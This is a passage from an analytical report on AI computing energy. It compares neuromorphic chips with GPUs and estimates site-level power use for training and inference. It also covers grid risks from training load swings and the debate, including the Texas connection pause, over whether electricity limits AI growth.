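Energy use also depends on the type of calculation. SpiNNaker2 reached 2.77 × 10^12 8-bit operations per second per watt when all the data was already in its own memory. That is about the same as the H100's nominal figure without sparsity, though SpiNNaker2 uses a much older manufacturing process. When Scholze and colleagues included transfers from external memory, which chip used less energy depended on the layer. On a large matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 used 17.1 mJ and an A100 used 4.2 mJ. On a layer that takes one input at a time, SpiNNaker2 used 0.76 mJ and the A100 used 2.6 mJ. But the A100's software couldn't run fewer than 17 inputs at once, so 2.6 mJ was the energy for 17 inputs. SpiNNaker2 processes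 inputs to such layers in groups of four. With every slot full, the A100 would use 0.16 mJ per input and SpiNNaker2 would use 0.19 mJ.

Other tests use weaker baselines. *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025) reports that SpiNNaker2 used 24 and 32 times less energy than a GTX 1650 on two simple control tasks. The GTX 1650 is a budget gaming card, and tasks this small leave most of any GPU idle.

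Many neuromorphic studies also leave out the energy used by the host computer that loads the network and feeds it data. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that SpiNNaker2 used less time and energy than an ordinary processor or a GPU while the network was running, but communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times more energy than the same step on the other two. *FeNN* (2025) compares an experimental spiking accelerator with a Jetson by measuring power at the wall socket. The accelerator used about half as much energy, although both systems used most of their energy on the display and background tasks.

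None of these studies compares total energy use at equal accuracy, including the host's energy, with that of a current data-centre GPU running a full batch, which is the comparison that would be useful to a large AI operator.

### Obstacles to large deployments

On-chip memory limits the size of the model. One 80 GB A100 holds as much data as about 357 NorthPole chips. DeBole and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers. The KV cache uses the same memory, so doubling the context from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens cut the number of users from 28 to 14 and halved the rack's output. Loihi 2 has even less room. It needs 31 chips per 370 million parameters, so the largest Loihi 2 system, with 1,152 chips, would hold a model of about 14 billion parameters.

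Adding external memory brings back the data movement that these chips are designed to avoid. On SpiNNaker2, external memory transfers took up most of the time in large matrix multiplications. Spreading a model over more chips avoids these transfers but adds links between chips, which are one reason Loihi 2's measured energy was so far above the one-chip estimate.

Nearly all the training behind these results took place on GPUs. NorthPole only does inference, and DeBole and colleagues spent up to two weeks on eight H100s adapting an existing model to its number formats. SpiNNaker2 can train small networks. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) reports that a training step took 61 ms at 0.45 W on SpiNNaker2 and 6.6 ms at 13.5 W on an RTX 4070, so SpiNNaker2 took about nine times as long but used about a third of the energy. The GPU was in a shared workstation,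 where other programs may have added to its power draw.

The software also lags behind the hardware. SpiNNaker2's tools support only some types of neural-network layer. Dresden has installed 35,000 of the chips, with about 5 million cores in total, but the software for running large jobs across them is still in development. On Loihi 2, Kasenbacher and colleagues had to drop patterns larger than 5 by 5 pixels because the results weren't reliable.

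The chips' developers have responses to most of these limitations. IBM's researchers argue that many businesses need small, specialised models rather than the largest ones, and that an air-cooled NorthPole rack fits into an existing data centre without new power or cooling. Scholze and colleagues say that SpiNNaker2 was not designed only for conventional networks. They propose spreading larger models over several chips, and they expect the big savings to come from new models designed to be sparse. One such language model used 65 mJ per inference on SpiNNaker2 and 1.19 J on an A100, an 18-fold saving, though inference took eight times as long on SpiNNaker2 and the A100 ran with a batch size of one. Abreu and colleagues point out that Loihi 2's slowdown levels off once a model spans five chips, so they expect larger models to scale well.

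These arguments are reasonable for robots, sensors and small business models. They apply less to operators of frontier models, who already get much of the same saving from large batches.

### Synaptic events and FLOP

SpiNNaker2 can perform about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second when it multiplies matrices. When it simulates spiking networks, it handles about 1.8 billion synaptic events per second, 2,500 times fewer. Its processor cores handle these events in software, using several instructions per event to find the right weight and add it in the right place. If the chip drew 1.25 W while processing events, as it did in a test that kept all its cores busy, each event would use about 680 pJ. An 8-bit operation in its matrix circuits uses 0.49 pJ at the same voltage.

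A synaptic event is not equivalent to a FLOP and can't be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate. A plain spike needs one addition, but a spike on Loihi 2 can also carry a number, which adds a multiplication. Both operations usually use integers, so they aren't floating-point operations. The European guidelines treat all number formats equally, which would settle that point but not whether to count skipped operations. In a layer with a million weights, a conventional pass takes 2 million operations, while one time step with 5% of inputs spiking takes 50,000 additions. A regulator who counted only the operations performed would record 40 times less computation than one who counted the conventional equivalent, and the gap would change with the data and the number of time steps. Legal thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP would need a rule for skipped operations before they could apply to a large spiking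 model.

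## From a site's power budget to computation

A site with a 100 MW grid connection can't run 100 MW of AI chips, because conversion losses, cooling and the rest of the computing equipment take part of the power. These shares determine how many chips the site can power.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at thousands of volts, but a chip runs at about 1 V. In the usual layout, as NVIDIA describes it, a transformer lowers the supply voltage, for example from 35,000 V to 415 V. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery-backed unit that keeps servers running when the grid fails. Power supplies in the rack convert the alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC), typically at 48 V, and regulators beside each chip lower that to about 1 V. A typical chain has up to five conversion steps, according to *Vendors gearing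 up for 800V DC adoption* (Bizo, 2026).

Every step loses some energy. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, give these typical losses:

| Stage | Loss | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution within the site | 2–3% | PUE |
| UPS | 2–4% | PUE |
| Rack power supply | 4–6% | IT power |
| Voltage regulators at the chip | 8–12% | IT power |

Multiplying these efficiencies together leaves 77% to 85% of the energy, before accounting for cooling. Newer converters lose less. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) calculates from makers' efficiency curves that 91% of the power entering a rack at 240 V would reach the chip under a steady load, compared with the 83% to 88% implied by the last two rows of the table.

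The third column helps avoid counting losses twice, because PUE already covers distribution, the UPS and the building's cooling. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, the range Mughees and colleagues assume, these take 9% to 17% of a site's energy. But in the breakdown that *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses for data centres that rent out space, computing equipment gets only 56% of the energy, which corresponds to a PUE of about 1.8.

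A GPU's power rating probably includes the losses from its own regulators. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, which are Blackwell chips that NVIDIA packages with its own processors. The paper's rack budget adds regulator losses for everything except the GPUs and processors.

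Each level of Meta's power supply has its own limit. A main switchboard can carry about 3 MW, of which planners reserve 2.7 MW for computing and 0.3 MW for cooling. Below it, panels rated at up to 197.5 kW feed the racks. A rack with 36 GPUs has a budget of 49.2 kW, of which the GPUs can take 34.6 kW. In summer, cooling briefly needed more power than planners had expected, which left less for everything else on the switchboard.

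Denser racks also strain the wiring. A 1 MW rack at 48 V would need about 20,000 amperes, and the power a conductor loses as heat grows with the square of the current. NVIDIA therefore plans to distribute power at 800 V DC. Song and colleagues report that this would need 45% less copper than 415 V AC.

### Energy per useful operation

The factors combine into one formula:

site energy per useful operation = (E_peak ÷ U) × k × PUE

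E_peak is the chip's rated power divided by its peak speed, and U is utilisation. The server overhead k is the power a server actually draws divided by the combined rated power of its AI chips, so it also accounts for chips that draw less than their rating.

For the eight-H100 server that Latif and colleagues measured, k is 1.41 during Llama 2 training and 1.51 in the heaviest stress test. Meta's rack budget gives 1.42, or about 1.58 with the switches that connect the racks. Meta's figures are planned rather than measured, but they suggest that 1.5 is reasonable for training.

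For an H100 with a peak figure of 0.71 pJ per operation, utilisation of 40%, server overhead of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2, the site uses 3.2 pJ per useful operation, 4.5 times the data-sheet figure. Utilisation accounts for a factor of 2.5 and energy used outside the chip for a factor of 1.8.

### A large training run

Here is the same method applied to a hypothetical training run:

| Input | Value | Basis |
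|---|---|---|
| Computation | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Assumption: five times California's threshold |
| Energy at peak | 0.71 pJ per FLOP | H100's rated power and 16-bit peak speed |
| Utilisation | 40% | Assumption: the European Commission's example uses 50% |
| Server overhead | 1.5 | Rounded from Latif and colleagues' measurements |
| IT power | 946 MW | Epoch AI's September 2026 capacity figure for the largest operating AI data centre, assumed to be all IT power |

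At peak efficiency the chips would use 5 × 10^26 × 0.71 pJ, or 3.6 × 10^14 J. Dividing by 0.4 gives 8.9 × 10^14 J, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.33 × 10^15 J. One gigawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^12 J, so the run needs about 370 GWh of IT energy. A 946 MW site would deliver that in about 16 days.

Such a site would hold about 900,000 H100s at 1,050 W each, including each GPU's share of server power. If the 946 MW were instead the site's total power, a PUE of 1.2 would leave 788 MW for computing, and the run would take almost 20 days. The energy would fall to about 235 GWh at the B200's nominal 0.45 pJ, with the other inputs unchanged.

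Utilisation is the least certain input. Mughees and colleagues write that accelerator utilisation in training often approaches 80%, which would halve the estimate to 185 GWh, but they probably mean busy time rather than useful operations. Hardware failures also add energy. After a failure, a run goes back to its last checkpoint (a saved copy) and repeats the lost work, as Microsoft's Ricardo Bianchini points out in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The estimate covers this only if the 40% utilisation figure is an average over the whole run, including repeated work and stoppages.

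### One megawatt of inference

For inference, measured joules per token can replace the first part of the formula. Chung and colleagues measured 0.209 J per token for Qwen 3 32B on a B200, counting only the GPU. With a server overhead of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.2, both assumed here, the total is 0.38 J, so one megawatt from the grid produces about 2.7 million tokens per second. Their range for a whole facility, 1.4 to 2 times the GPU's energy, gives 2.4 to 3.4 million.

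Tokens are a poor measure of service because some answers need far more of them than others. With the same model and overheads, and the most efficient settings Chung and colleagues found, one megawatt could support about 5,800 conversational replies per second but only about 250 reasoning answers per second.

Both rates are calculated for GPUs that always have a full batch. Demand for inference varies with the time of day and the day of the week, and servers left idle at night still draw power, so the average output per megawatt would be lower.

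### Fitting more chips under the same limit

The cheapest way to add capacity is to stop planning for every machine to draw its rated maximum. In Latif and colleagues' laboratory, each rack holds five eight-GPU servers, which together would draw 51 kW at their rated power. Six servers would stay below 51 kW even if each drew the highest power recorded in any test, so the team concluded that the existing racks could each hold a sixth.

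An operator can go further through oversubscription, which means installing equipment whose combined maximum power draw exceeds the supply and counting on the machines not all peaking together. This works better for inference than for training, where GPUs peak together. In 2023, Microsoft researchers applied it to inference with a system called POLCA, which slows low-priority jobs first when a group of servers nears its power limit. In their simulations, POLCA let the operator install 30% more servers with little loss of speed. The researchers used A100s and the language models of the time, so current services may be able to add more or fewer servers.

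Meta's planners had a training cluster to fill, and they lowered the limit on every GPU instead. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 W. With a lower limit each GPU is slower, but more of them fit:

site throughput = site power × (speed per GPU ÷ site power per GPU)

| Limit per GPU | Speed per GPU | Throughput of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

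These are projections from simulated training runs. As the power limit is lowered, speed falls slowly at first because a GPU spends part of each step waiting for memory or for other GPUs, and the limit hardly affects those parts. Memory speed, for example, stays constant down to 1,000 W but is 15% lower at 800 W. Each additional GPU also needs processors, switches and fans that draw the same power whatever the GPU's limit, so if the limit is too low, they use too much of the power budget.

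Ardestani and colleagues settled on 960 W, which allowed about 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. Other constraints, such as the number of ports on the network switches, limited the final count to about 83,000. They also planned for 2.7 MW of computing per switchboard, 8% more than the 2.5 MW Meta had previously used.

Once the machines were running, measurements showed enough spare power to raise the limit to 1,020 W, which improved performance by 2% to 3%. The racks' power supplies had been reporting more power than the racks drew, and comparing their readings with those from sensors on the panels corrected the error.

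A system called Dimmer now manages the remaining margin. Because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads (a panel can run 10% over its limit for 17 minutes, or 40% over for a minute), Dimmer can average power over seven seconds and ignore brief spikes. When a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its limit, Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs it feeds. Dimmer tries to spare the largest jobs, and it spreads the cut evenly within a job because one slow GPU delays all the others. If a server loses contact with Dimmer, the server returns to a preset safe limit.

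Meta's three steps raised throughput by about 10%, 2% and 2%. Replacing H100s with GB200s under the same power budget raised it by about 90%, so a new generation of chips raises throughput far more than careful power management does. Uneven placement of racks still left 5% to 10% of the power unused, because a training job across the whole site can run only as fast as its most heavily loaded switchboard allows.

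Operators can also move work to times when power is available. Training is easier to postpone than answering waiting users because it can pause at a checkpoint. It is also less valuable, according to an estimate cited by Song and colleagues that interruptible work such as training is worth less than a tenth as much per megawatt-hour as on-demand services. They also describe a trial in which a 130 kW GPU cluster cut its power use when the grid needed it and kept high-priority jobs running. A site that serves users by day could train at night, though this is difficult if the training run needs every GPU.

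### Why training makes power swing

In a large training run, each GPU processes its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others before the weights change. The GPUs all compute at the same time and then wait for the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes using that regularity to detect training from outside.

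*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern using published measurements. In the model, the training cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, computing takes 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by 30% on average during the exchange. The fine-tuning cycle repeats more slowly, and power falls by 80%.

Other sources report deeper drops in power during training. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a design for a rack power supply, reports an 80% drop within milliseconds for an H100. Mughees and colleagues write that a whole facility can fall from near full power to 20–25% of full power within seconds when chips synchronise or save a checkpoint. Software accounts for part of the variation, since power falls less when a program exchanges results while it is still computing.

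The 50,000 H100s in a run of that size have a combined power rating of 35 MW. A 30% drop from that level would remove 10.5 MW of load, and an 80% drop would remove 28 MW, not counting the rest of the servers. At the largest sites, the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026).

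The swings also waste some energy on site, because converters are less efficient at low load. Joshi and colleagues considered a load that alternates between 5 kW and 510 W once a second. Efficiency fell to 89.5%, compared with 91.0% for a steady load with the same average. Their example is close to the worst case. Efficiency was nearly the same at 5 kW and 2.8 kW, so a 30% dip should waste much less energy.

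### Risks to the grid

A grid has to match supply and demand continuously, but power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to follow a large rise in demand, according to NVIDIA. Some grid operators therefore limit how fast a large customer's demand may change. Song and colleagues give limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta and up to 60 MW per minute in Denmark. A training run whose demand drops by 30 MW in a fraction of a second far exceeds both limits.

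Regular swings in power draw can also resonate with the grid. Generators in distant parts of a grid oscillate against one another at natural frequencies of roughly 0.1 to 2 Hz, a range that includes the rate of training steps. A load that swings at exactly one of these frequencies causes a larger oscillation than a slow change of the same size would. For a simple oscillator, the amplification is 1/(2ζ), where the damping ratio ζ measures how quickly oscillations die out. With ζ at 5%, the amplification is tenfold.

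Ko and Zhu simulated how swings in data centres' power demand affect standard models of the western and northeastern North American grids. Oscillations in the grid could grow stronger when the swings stayed within a narrow band of frequencies or when a single site was larger. Spreading data centres over more places could also worsen the oscillations, because the sites then disturbed several of the grid's natural frequencies. Ko and Zhu had no measurements from the newest large sites, so these results show what could happen under their assumptions.

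The best-documented real oscillation, described by Mughees and colleagues, lasted for months in Virginia at about 14.7 Hz, roughly ten times faster than training steps. Investigators traced it to a single data-centre campus. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that AI training can also fluctuate at 5 to 30 Hz within its computing phase. The control circuits of power converters can fluctuate in the same range, so the frequency alone doesn't identify the cause.

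Weak grids damp fast oscillations less than strong grids do. Mughees and colleagues report a simulation of a 1 GW data centre in which the damping ratio fell from 0.23 to 0.15 as the grid connection became weaker. The simulated system remained stable in every case that met the operating limits.

The largest sudden losses of data-centre load so far were caused by faults on the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led data centres to switch about 1,500 MW to their own backup supplies. In July 2026, a similar fault took more than 3,000 MW of load off the grid. Smoothing out the power drawn by training would not have prevented either event, because the sites' protective equipment was responding to a disturbance from outside.

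### Smoothing the load

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, presents production data on power swings and tests remedies on real hardware and in simulation. One remedy, now available in the GB200, lets the operator set a minimum power draw, limit how quickly power rises or falls, and keep the GPU drawing power for a while after its work stops.

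Meta smooths power in software instead. A small program runs alongside training and gives idle matrix circuits meaningless calculations, which can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. It uses no external memory, and it backs off when its instructions take longer than usual, a sign that training needs the circuits. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses from a site-wide run and slowed the application by less than 3%. They had considered starting the program only when power dropped, but that would have required major changes to the training software, and their power monitoring was too slow to trigger it.

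Besides causing a slowdown, the meaningless calculations use electricity. A load that draws 100 MW for two thirds of each second and 70 MW for the remaining third averages 90 MW. Filling the dips completely raises the average to 100 MW, which means 11% more energy for the same training. If the load dropped by 80% instead of 30% for the same length of time, the increase would be 36%. Ardestani and colleagues don't report the extra energy used at Meta's site.

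Storage can flatten the same load by charging during the dips and discharging during the peaks. In the 100 MW example, it has to absorb and release only 6.7 MJ per cycle, or 1.9 kWh. Losing a tenth of that energy on each round trip would add less than 1% to the site's consumption. Wear is the harder problem, because the storage goes through more than 80,000 cycles a day. Capacitors tolerate this much better than batteries but hold little energy. Longer dips call for batteries. For example, a checkpoint pause that cuts power by 80 MW for ten seconds takes 220 kWh to cover.

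*EasyRider* puts the hardware in the rack, where it turns an 80% drop in power within milliseconds into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Many sites could also use the batteries they already have. Song and colleagues cite one study that found UPS batteries are in use for less than 0.1% of their working life, and another that described them as a cost-effective way to smooth AI loads. Operators would have to keep enough charge in reserve for a power cut.

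On a site that is short of power, storage has another advantage over meaningless calculations, because the grid connection has to supply only the average power, 90 MW instead of 100 MW in the example. An operator whose contract limits peak demand could therefore run about 11% more chips.

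## Whether electricity is the limit on AI growth

Meta fit roughly 10% more computing under a fixed power supply by managing power carefully. That gain is small compared with the growth in demand. According to Epoch AI, the power of the industry's largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Growth at that pace needs new grid connections and power plants, which usually take longer to complete than a data centre.

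### Demand and forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the figure for 2025 at 485 TWh, up 17%, and projects 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of world demand. These totals equal an average draw of 55 GW in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030. The projection has hardly changed since April 2025, when the IEA expected 945 TWh, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

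Electricity consumption by data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects it to triple by 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The agency thinks shortages of equipment, chips and grid connections make faster growth unlikely in the near term, though it sees room for more after 2030.

Forecasts for the United States vary much more. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton) compares the main ones, which all start from roughly 180 TWh in 2024. For 2030, the IEA projects 426 TWh, while the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) gives a range of 383 to 793 TWh. EPRI starts from announced construction projects, and many such projects never open, so Mytton treats its numbers as a guide to where developers want power. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that EPRI's range is 9% to 17% of American electricity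 and that its estimates are about 60% higher than those it made two years earlier.

Ostrovsky extends the industry's growth trend and calculates that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade. Running at 71% of capacity, they would use about 620 TWh a year, nearly 50% more than the IEA projects for all data centres in the country.

### How much of the growth efficiency covers

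As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates most of these figures from satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

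The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. A record that kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's level would reach about 3,600 MW by then. The gap doesn't prove a slowdown, because Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun, and developers can finish a large one in under two years.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power has doubled about every ten. Over 70 months, these rates would give ten doublings of computing but only seven of power. The other three would have to come from better efficiency, at one doubling every 23 months, which is close to the 40% a year by which Epoch AI says AI chips improve. Better chips therefore account for about three of every ten doublings in computing, and extra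 electricity accounts for the rest.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 2019 to 2025, found slower growth but a similar split. The performance of the leading machines rose 2.5-fold a year and their power doubled. Over five years that comes to about 98 times the performance for 32 times the power, so efficiency contributed a factor of only three. (The study's separate estimate of a 34% annual efficiency gain would make it a little over four.)

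If the power available to the largest machines stopped growing, their performance could still rise by about 40% a year. A hundredfold increase would then take almost 14 years instead of five.

### Why power arrives late

A developer in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, may wait up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Much of the delay comes before anyone starts building power lines.

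Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes how power plants get connected to the grid, a procedure similar to the one for large users. The grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new plant attached, works out which lines and substations would overload, and quotes a price for upgrading them. The developer then accepts or withdraws. If it accepts, the operator designs the physical connection and quotes again. The utility begins the upgrades only after an agreement is signed. The median plant's wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

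Joining the queue costs almost nothing and operators mostly take requests in order, so developers file speculative requests or apply to connect the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can disrupt the studies of projects later in the queue, because the operator may have assumed the withdrawn project would pay for an upgrade. In one extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating. Operators now study projects in groups, which reduces this problem, but the backlog has kept growing. *Works in Progress* proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, so that developers with serious projects could pay to go first.

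Waiting for equipment adds further delay. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and manufacturers have a backlog of several years. An investor at a conference covered by Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* said the average cost of a gas plant has risen from about $1,000 per kilowatt a decade ago to more than $3,000. Transformer supply is another constraint because the same factories must supply data centres and the grid upgrades that serve them.

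Developers also need the consent of the people nearby, who may object to noise, water use, pollution from generators or the prospect of higher bills.

### The Texas pause

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. In October 2025, it had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centres. By August 2026, requests from all large users had reached 474 GW, about nine tenths of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The most power the grid had ever delivered was 91 GW, on 22 July (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

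On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre in the queue and approve no more connections until the audit was complete. Developers had to disclose their finances, owners, expected power and water use, on-site generation and plans to limit the effect on neighbours. The order covers data centres of any size or purpose, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). It probably does not apply to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that run entirely on their own generators.

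ERCOT responded the same day by postponing Batch Zero, its first study of large users as a group, and barring data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more from starting to draw power, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners then found some construction permits were still going through, so the state's environmental agency suspended those and shut down its automated filing system.

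The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Its audit reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws, so the pause could outlast the audit.

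Much of the 474 GW was never likely to arrive. When ERCOT sorted projects for Batch Zero in September, it gave 66.4 GW conditional places in its top tier, put 127.9 GW in a second tier and excluded 302.2 GW. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility commission, had already predicted that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Applicants for Batch Zero had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). That comes to $50 million for a 1 GW site. The Information cites an estimate from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a site of that size can cost $50 billion, including its chips. The deposit would be 0.1% of that cost, which is small enough to risk on a site that may never open.

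But the top tier alone equals almost three quarters of the grid's record peak. A developer that depends on the grid can't avoid the pause by offering to pay more for electricity.

### The case that power is the constraint

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that large cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already have. Developers therefore care more about how soon a site can get power than about land, the price of electricity or even access to the best chips. If that is right, buying more chips won't let these companies do more computation until they get more power.

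Industry leaders agree that electricity is a limit. Huang has said that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said the company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. All these companies would benefit from faster permits and a bigger grid, so their statements are partly lobbying.

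Their spending is better evidence. When xAI opened its first Memphis site in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI brought in 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for more grid power, which is usually cheaper and more reliable.

Power plants are also in short supply in some places. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid operator, failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet its forecast demand, and ERCOT expects a shortfall in the summer of 2028. More transmission lines won't help during hours when there is too little electricity to send.

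### Electricity as a share of the cost

Epoch AI took the opposite view in a December 2025 newsletter, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky says electricity costs so little compared with the hardware that a company able to afford the chips can probably afford the power.

A cost model by Epoch AI allows a rough check. It describes an American data centre with 1 GW of IT capacity, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%, which pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Such a site would use

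1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,100 GWh a year

at a cost of about $0.59 billion. The model's total is $8.5 billion a year, which includes a yearly share of the chips and buildings.

| Electricity price | Yearly electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents per kWh | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Twice as much | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
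| Three times as much | $1.77 billion | $9.7 billion | 18% |

Tripling the price of electricity raises the cost of the site's computing by only 14%. But if the owner has already bought the chips, a finished site with no power still costs about $660 million a month, so a three-month wait costs more than a year of electricity at triple the price. This explains CSIS's observation that developers will pay almost anything for early power, and it fits Ostrovsky's argument equally well.

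Generators are affordable too. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. The 1 GW site would need 1.5 to 1.9 GW of generators. At $3,000 per kilowatt, they would cost $4.4 billion to $5.8 billion, around a tenth of Huang's $50 billion. Analysts at Bernstein put generators and turbines at about 6% of a typical data centre's capital cost and transformers at about 5%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

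On-site power can also be set up quickly. Ostrovsky cites a 140 MW xAI site that opened in 122 days with gas turbines. But nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near the company's turbines in Memphis.

But developers can't all get turbines sooner by paying more, because turbine makers have a backlog of orders. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will always be faster than a grid connection, and found that only about a fifth of the planned American projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, which would help a great deal but would not replace the grid.

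The grid's existing spare capacity is a cheaper option. Operators build to meet demand in a few peak hours a year, and in 2024 ERCOT left 42% of its capacity unused half the time. According to an estimate Ostrovsky cites, American grids could accommodate 76 GW of new load if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, and made all of those cuts at peak times.

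He admits that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A service that users are waiting on would need batteries, generators or spare machines elsewhere. Batteries typically run down within hours, so they suit a brief evening peak better than a week-long heatwave. The IEA expects data centres to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to absorb rapid swings in AI power demand.

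### Chips, memory and capital

A new data centre needs chips as well as power. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Without that memory, manufacturers can't finish the chips, and part of a data centre that already has power stays empty.

The argument that capital is the limit rests on how much the data centres would cost. The Information quotes a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, at a total cost approaching $7 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, five large American technology companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in. A company in that position has to draw on savings or outside money to keep building.

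Outside financing has been available so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Per gigawatt, the chips required roughly three times as much debt as the powered buildings that house them.

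The terms show how much the lenders relied on stronger companies. Broadcom, a chip company that gains from each TPU sale, guaranteed most of the TPU debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid after the rest pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026, but the evidence comes from one company in a good year for AI investment, and the IEA warns that construction will depend on what investors expect AI to earn.

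Companies could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many chips are waiting for power and how many powered halls are waiting for chips, but they have little reason to do so. Overall growth is evidence against the strongest claims that electricity limits AI growth. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres built for AI more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of more than doubling annually, despite the queues for power. However, sites opening now may have secured their power before the queues got so long, so the next few years will be a harder test.

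So far, electricity has mostly limited where and when companies build. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin similarly describes the shortage as local, with campuses growing faster than the grid connections that serve them.

### Whether efficiency reduces total energy use

More efficient chips could ease the shortage, unless cheaper computation leads people to use so much more of it that the energy saving disappears. Economists call this the rebound effect. If chips use half as much energy per operation, total energy use falls only if the number of operations less than doubles.

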